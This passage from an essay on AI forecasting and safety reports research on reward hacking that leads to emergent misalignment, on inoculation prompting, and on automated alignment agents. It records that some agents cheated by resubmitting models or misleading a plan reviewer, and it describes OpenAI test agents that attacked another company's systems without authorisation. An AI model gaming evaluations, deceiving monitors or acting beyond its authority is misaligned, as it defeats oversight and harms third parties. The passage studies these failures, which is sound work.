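The optimists assume that training will keep whatever produces good behaviour now. If developers rely less on human text, or give models work that nobody can check, the long record of good behaviour will have come from a process that is no longer in use. The pessimists assume that what systems can do or how they learn will change, but they expect no matching change in safety methods. Byrnes's forecast is particularly vulnerable to this objection, because AI research that changes enough to produce a new type of system may also produce new ways to control it.

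Present behaviour alone can't show which causes will last. Experiments can do somewhat better, by changing one part of training at a time.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025, examined training environments like those the company uses for its own models, where a model can sometimes earn a high score by cheating. The study reports that models that learned to cheat also became seriously misaligned in other situations, even though the training had not rewarded this wider misbehaviour.

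The study also found that the problem was reduced when developers told the model in the training prompt that exploiting the loophole was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The usual explanation is that a model otherwise learns to cheat in a context where cheating is wrong, which strengthens a general pattern of bad conduct. If the prompt permits the shortcut, taking it no longer fits that pattern.

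*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested both findings again. Misalignment rose clearly once a model began to hack its rewards, but not in models that never learned to hack. With the changed prompt, which differed by a few sentences, models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores on these tests were very similar to those of models that never had.

The same paper reports another attempt to achieve this, which trained models on invented documents stating that reward hacking was compatible with good conduct. The models then expressed this belief much more often, even under hostile questioning and in debate, but the training failed to protect them, as the paper's subtitle reports. A developer who checked only what the models said would have concluded that the training worked.

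Changing the prompt also has limits. In separate work in 2025, Anthropic found that it is hard to predict which prompts will protect a model, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common fixes can hide misalignment, so that a model passes ordinary tests but still misbehaves when a particular trigger appears.

These results support part of each extrapolation. Cotra and Karnofsky were right that rewarding a flawed measure can produce unwanted behaviour that goes well beyond exploiting the flaw. The optimists were right that developers could find an easy correction without replacing the method, but developers could look for one only because they had noticed the fault. Hubinger points out that all the misaligned models so far have been easy to recognise, often because their bad intentions appeared in their written reasoning. He expects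 more capable models to hide such intentions better.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

AI systems may also help correct faults faster. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten problems, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and compliance with harmful requests. For each problem, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, and shared their results. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

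The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.40 to 0.85, for example, closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents' overall result was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A separate check rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

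Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, they also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This is direct evidence that training can satisfy one measure without achieving what it is meant to measure, and that using several different measures helps.

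The study also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed 20%. But the 20% is an average over six people's ideas, while the 85% comes from the best method in each of several long searches. Anthropic says the agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one. The agents, unlike the people, could also revise their work after seeing the scores. Chen and colleagues therefore see the results as support for dividing the work, with agents finding promising methods on a scale that people can't match and people then refining them, rather than as a direct comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

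In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had to correct a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the corrected version scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

This matters because developers hope to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe. But the two models tested were close in strength. They scored 156 and 158 on Epoch's capabilities index, a gap of about seven weeks at the recent rate of 14 to 16 points a year. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could supervise a much stronger one.

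Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. In others, agents imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true number may be higher, since the monitor relied largely on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning.

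The study's agents make the test-and-correct loop in Cotra's story much faster and cheaper, but developers still depend on that loop because the agents can improve only what someone has already learned to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They add that their fixes may not survive extensive further reinforcement learning, and that safety could fall behind capability if serious faults appear only in tasks that last for days.

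Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a worse possibility, in which automated research on questions that people can't easily judge contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then believe a new model was safe when it wasn't. This could happen even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone.

### Correction before and after harm

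The faults these studies found were in models under test, and researchers reduced them before they affected anyone outside. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's systems without authorisation. OpenAI says it concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after the other company disclosed the attack.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August. After a further incident on 20 September, it announced a broader pause that covered most training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably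 stayed within what it was authorised to do.

In July, OpenAI made the correction after the harm had occurred, but with GPT-6.1 Astra it did so before the public could use the model. This counts in favour of internal testing, although nobody can say whether OpenAI would have taken the results as seriously without the earlier incidents. Researchers had published warnings about such behaviour for years, yet the company stopped training only after the behaviour had caused damage.

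The pauses are also some evidence against Cotra's premise about racing, since a company that gives up weeks of training and a planned product is not simply pushing ahead. But her premise concerns what companies do as their models approach the ability to defeat humanity, when the danger and the commercial value would be far greater. A pause of a few weeks, followed by new training and another incident, doesn't show that they would stop in time.

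Relying on fixing problems after they cause harm makes sense when people notice the harm, trace it to its cause, survive it and fix the method. The July attack was visible and limited, and OpenAI identified its source within about a week. The September incident suggests that the first fixes were incomplete. This kind of trial and error may still be good enough for most faults in commercial AI, as it was for many earlier technologies. But it doesn't protect against a first failure that people can't reverse, and penalising the failures people catch may leave others uncorrected.

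Hubinger therefore wants developers to prepare for training systems whose behaviour they can no longer check by inspecting it. He proposes deliberately building faults into small models and testing in advance which training methods remove them. Researchers would know which faults they had put in, so they could see whether a method had removed a fault or only hidden it. The results would still have to hold for much more powerful models.

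## How to forecast when the causes may change

A forecaster can allow for a change in causes without knowing when it will happen. Economists have worked on this problem for decades, because changes in government policy alter the patterns of behaviour seen in earlier data.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship found under one policy may not hold under another. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. If a government deliberately raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect higher prices and adjust wages to them, and the link would disappear. Lucas wanted economists to model why people make decisions, so they could predict how a new policy would change those decisions.

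Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar argument about AI around 2004. Kurzweil had forecast that a $1,000 computer would match a human brain in 2023, and that computing power would continue along the same curve for decades afterwards. Yudkowsky recalls in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that he asked Kurzweil why the curve wouldn't change once AI systems could do research thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil answered that the faster research was what would keep computing power on the curve. Yudkowsky thought this treated the graph as more basic than the human work that had produced it. But Kurzweil could still be right if each improvement is harder to find than the last, because research would then have to speed up to keep progress steady.

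### Reacting to noise or missing a break

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry concluded that forecasts suffer most from a shift in the level around which a series moves. A model fitted to the old level keeps predicting a return to it, so its errors all go in the same direction. They showed that methods that adapt quickly, such as starting each forecast from the latest value, can then do better than a model with more economic theory.

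Quick adaptation has a price, which a simple smoothing rule shows. After each new observation, the forecaster moves the forecast a fraction α of the way towards it:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (observation − old forecast).

If the level is constant and observations scatter around it with variance σ², reacting to the scatter adds α/(2 − α) × σ² to the variance of the forecast error. If the level shifts, the forecast still lacks a share (1 − α)^*k* of the shift after *k* observations.

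| Fraction α | Extra error variance from noise | Observations needed to absorb 90% of a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% of σ² | 22 |
| 0.5 | 33% of σ² | 4 |
| 1 | 100% of σ² | 1 |

No value of α is good in both columns. In an AI trend, the growth rate is the level that may shift. A forecaster choosing between METR's doubling times since 2019 and since 2024 faces the same trade-off, because the recent data are better if the growth rate has really changed but worse if a few models happened to do well.

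Knowing the causes can help with this choice. Armstrong and his colleague Fred Collopy proposed that forecasters write down the "causal forces" acting on a series, meaning the direction in which its known causes push it. The forecaster then extends the recent trend if those causes support it, and assumes no trend if they oppose it. For AI, rising investment and growing numbers of chips and researchers support an upward trend. But this settles only the direction, not whether horizons will double every four months or every 18 months.

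### Splitting AI progress into drivers

A forecaster can predict the speed of AI progress by estimating each driver separately and combining the results. The usual combined measure is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles when developers need only half as much compute to train an equally capable model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast these and other drivers are growing.

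| Driver | Recent growth | Likely limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 | Electricity, chips, money |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3 times a year, with estimates from 1.5 to 10 | Computation for experiments, ceilings on particular algorithms |
| Data | No good estimate | Supply of high-quality material |
| Money | AI company revenue about 3 times a year | Investors' confidence, size of the economy |

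Among the drivers that have been estimated, efficiency is the most uncertain. The computation needed to match GPT-2 in text prediction fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study with an estimate of threefold a year for text prediction, and two with estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole training process. Estimates for the latest models are especially weak because little is known about how much computation companies have used for training since 2024.

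Such differences compound quickly. Efficiency that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years (3^5), while efficiency that grows sixfold every year grows 7,776-fold (6^5), which is 32 times as much. Training compute growing 4.5-fold a year would take about 2.3 years to increase 32-fold. The published estimates of 2.5-fold and tenfold growth a year differ by a factor of more than 1,000 after five years.

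Money limits the growth of compute, although falling chip prices and longer training runs also add to that growth. If AI companies together had revenue of $100 billion a year and it tripled every year, it would exceed the present output of the world economy, about $111 trillion, in 6.4 years. Growth must slow before then unless AI makes the economy much larger. Investors now fund much of the companies' spending, so growth could slow much sooner if they lose confidence.

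A shortage of data could also slow progress, but much of the gain in efficiency may consist of learning more from the same data. The drivers affect each other. Developers need compute to test new algorithms, so if compute stops growing, efficiency will probably grow more slowly too. Treating the drivers as independent will make the combined forecast look too certain.

### Cotra's biological anchors

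The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, she used biology to estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms. She considered six of these biological estimates, or "anchors", three of which are versions of the same idea.

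| Training would take about as much computation as | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A neural network comparable to the brain needs (three versions) | 10^32 to 10^37 | 65% |
| A network with one parameter per byte of the human genome needs | 10^33 | 10% |
| All nervous systems performed during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The three neural-network versions differ in how long a model must act before the developer can tell whether a change improved it. Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. For comparison, training GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 operations.

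She then estimated when someone could pay for it. She assumed that efficiency would double every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that figure to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's economic output. Her median estimate was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, with an 8% chance before 2030 and a 78% chance before 2100.

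A single requirement, 10^33 operations, is enough to show how these parts fit together. Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, puts the price in 2020 at one dollar for 10^17 operations, so the training would have cost $10^16. If efficiency doubles *e* times a year, the cost falls to what a developer is willing to pay after *t* years, where

10^16 × 2^(−(*e* + 0.4) × *t*) = 10^9 × 2^((*t* − 5)/2).

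The 0.4 is the number of times the price halves each year. Taking logarithms gives *t* = 25.75/(*e* + 0.9).

| Efficiency doubles every | Growth per year | Training becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years (Cotra's assumption) | 1.3 times | About 2040 |
| 16 months (the main study she used) | 1.7 times | About 2036 |
| 7.6 months (a later estimate) | 3 times | About 2030 |

The full model has a later median mainly because it puts most of its weight on requirements above 10^33. But the table shows how much one assumption can change the forecast.

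### One wrong number

That assumption turned out to be the forecast's biggest error. Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, uses John Crox's comparison of the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had been fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but she had expected efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, and it grew by 200%. Over five years, efficiency would increase 3.7-fold at the rate she expected and 243-fold at the measured rate.

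Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of her forecasting model than on any other. Her main source covered six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, a period in which the computation needed to reach the same accuracy fell by a factor of 44. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because it might require advances on several problems at once, while image recognition is a narrow task that researchers could work on directly. Later research found that efficiency grows much faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements, so her adjustment was plausible but moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

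The retrospective also states that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6-fold figure calls for some caution because it equals the measured growth in physical compute alone, and her assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold. It may be an average that includes the faster growth in spending she expected before 2025.

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research. His version moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it and got 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but the match doesn't confirm the forecast, because 2030 hasn't arrived. The measurements test how fast Cotra expected computation to become affordable, but not whether 10^33 operations, or any other amount, would be enough.

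A different check had made the forecast look more reliable than it was. In his 2022 review, Alexander changed several assumptions at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He assumed that efficiency would grow faster, but also that the price of computation would fall more slowly and that the limit on spending would be lower, so the changes partly cancelled out. Varying one input at a time over its whole plausible range would have better shown how much the forecast depended on each. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges. Wider ranges for efficiency would have given more weight to early dates.

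### Yudkowsky's objection to the whole method

Yudkowsky thinks better numbers would not have fixed the method. In his essay, he argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first with any confidence, and ignorance of either of the others is enough to make the predicted date unreliable.

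His historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations per second by about 2010. Moravec had estimated that this was the computing power of a human brain, and he expected human-level AI at around the same time. Japan's Earth Simulator was already running at about 36 trillion operations per second in 2002, roughly eight years ahead of his forecast. Human-level AI had still not arrived by 2010, so the hardware trend was of little use for predicting it.

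Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Researchers look for the most efficient route to a result and seldom forget what they have learned, so he expected them to find one that needed less computation than any she had considered. He thought it was a mistake to treat such discoveries as part of a steady efficiency gain, because a new approach may use computation in a completely different way.

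Events since then support part of Yudkowsky's argument. Cotra's estimate seems to have been too late, because knowledge grew faster than she assumed. But no entirely new approach has replaced training large neural networks, and effective compute has remained a useful measure of progress. A driver-based forecast with the right rate of efficiency growth would have been much closer to what researchers now expect. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to lean towards earlier dates than such a model produces, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate how much earlier.

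### When AI speeds up AI research

A driver could also begin to feed on its own results. Better AI may help researchers find better algorithms, which make the next AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would keep progress accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. The loop is strong enough if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

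Each factor measures how much one quantity grows when another does. The return to research is how fast efficiency grows compared with research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both triple each year, so they set this return to 1. They measure capability on Epoch's index, where doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which makes the last factor 6.5. The product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises AI research productivity by more than about 15% (1/6.5). They estimate from engineers' reports about their own work that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that the effect is growing.

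With 9%, the product is about 0.59. If all the factors stayed constant, efficiency would eventually grow 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4, times as fast as it would without the feedback, and then hold that rate without accelerating further. The speed of progress alone is poor evidence for or against self-amplification. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration.

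The comparison of 9% with 15% depends heavily on uncertain estimates. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as one estimate suggests, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But the 9% may be far too high. The best models gain about 15 index points a year, and 9% per point would make research 3.6 times as productive after one year. Engineers' reports are weak evidence for such a large gain, because developers in METR's trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

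Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. AI may write code well but choose experiments badly, leaving human judgement as the bottleneck. Experiments also need computing power, and by one estimate they used about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024. Some gains also have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think growth spurts are likely, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until another part limits further progress. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy.

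This feedback is central to the model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Alexander's retrospective reports the group's guess that serious self-improvement would begin once time horizons reached a few weeks to a few months. Starting from 12 hours, it takes 3.3 doublings to reach three working weeks (120 hours) and 5.4 to reach three working months (about 500 hours). AI would therefore reach the threshold in 13 to 22 months if horizons doubled every four months, or in 23 to 38 months if they doubled every seven. The forecast depends about as much on the guessed threshold as on the doubling time.

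The writer Ramez Naam, a sceptic, reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). The steady rise of Epoch's index since 2024 also fits his view, because strong feedback should eventually make the index rise faster. Weaker feedback is still possible, and may be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding improvements. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress continues at its old rate despite such an increase, that is evidence for the sceptics.

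### A weighted two-year forecast

A forecaster who can't tell which causes will dominate can assign a probability to each possibility. Suppose an AI model has a time horizon of 12 hours, and the forecaster wants to predict the best model's horizon two years later. The probabilities here are only for illustration.

| Doubling time | What it would mean | Weight | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
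| 4 months | The recent fast pace continues | 45% | 768 hours |
| 7 months | Growth returns to its longer-run pace | 35% | 129 hours |
| 18 months | An important driver stalls | 20% | 30 hours |

The slow case is roughly what would happen if training compute stopped growing while efficiency kept tripling each year. When compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency accounts for about 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If horizons grow in step with effective compute, losing the other 58% would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to about 17 months.

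The median forecast is 129 hours, because the two slower cases together have a probability of 55%. The mean is much higher:

0.45 × 768 + 0.35 × 129 + 0.20 × 30 ≈ 397 hours.

This forecast gives no particular reason to expect 397 hours, which is far from all three cases. The median is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. If the weight on the fast case rose from 45% to 51%, the median would jump from 129 to 768 hours. The probability of reaching a useful threshold changes more gradually. The chance of at least 167 hours, a working month, is 45% if each case is exact. If each case has a typical error of one doubling in either direction, the chance is about 57%, because the seven-month case can then sometimes reach 167 hours too.

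New measurements should change the weights according to how well each case predicted them. After four months, the three cases predict horizons of 24, 18 and 14 hours. Suppose METR then measured 24 hours, with a 95% range of a factor of two in each direction. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of that measurement in that case, and the weights become about 60%, 32% and 8%. This one result can't show which case is right because their predictions are still close together. A measurement of 96 hours after a year would raise the fast case's weight to about 97%.

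METR's current tasks can't measure such horizons reliably, so forecasters also have to watch the causes of the trend. Cancelled data centres, electricity shortages, falling investment or new regulation that delays training would be evidence for the slow case. Faster growth in efficiency without a matching increase in research effort would be evidence for the fast case. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish their efficiency gains, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI use, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest giving research teams different amounts of labour and computing power to measure how far one can replace the other.

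### Does a list of causes improve the forecast?

Critics of trend lines argue that a forecast without a causal account is hardly evidence. The physicist David Deutsch has compared such a prediction to being told that a wizard did it. Someone who predicted Spain's economic growth in 2009 by extending the trend from the preceding years would have been badly wrong, and could not have known it from the earlier figures alone. On this view, people assume their conclusion when they extend AI revenue to a level that only human-level AI could explain. Revenue might instead stop growing because AI turns out to be less capable than they think.

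Defenders of trend lines reply that causal accounts usually leave out some of the ways progress could continue. It is easier to foresee the limits of a known driver, such as text running out or power stations taking years to build, than to imagine the methods that might replace it. A forecaster who lists drivers and their limits therefore tends to predict a slowdown too early. Even if every limit is real, the trend may continue because money and ambition keep drawing researchers towards other methods. Cotra's adjustment for efficiency fits this pattern, since the considerations she listed were mostly reasons for progress to be slower.

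However, the reply explains only why a new driver may appear, not why it should appear in time to keep the trend going. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and these "AI winters" lasted for years. Yet the playing strength of chess programs shows no obvious break in either period, so this history is ambiguous. The record also depends on which trends are counted. People remember the trends that continued despite experts' doubts better than the many that stopped, and nobody has compared the two approaches on a fair sample of AI trends.

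A causal forecast can correct for some of this bias by allowing for replacements that nobody has found yet. In the two-year example, a forecaster who looked only at known limits might give the slow case 40% and the fast case 25%. The median would still be 129 hours, but the mean would fall from 397 hours to about 249. If each case is treated as exact, the chance of a month-long horizon would fall from 45% to 25%. The possibility of replacements is a reason to move some weight back to the fast case. How much depends on how often replacements have arrived in time for comparable technologies, and on whether any candidates already work on a small scale.
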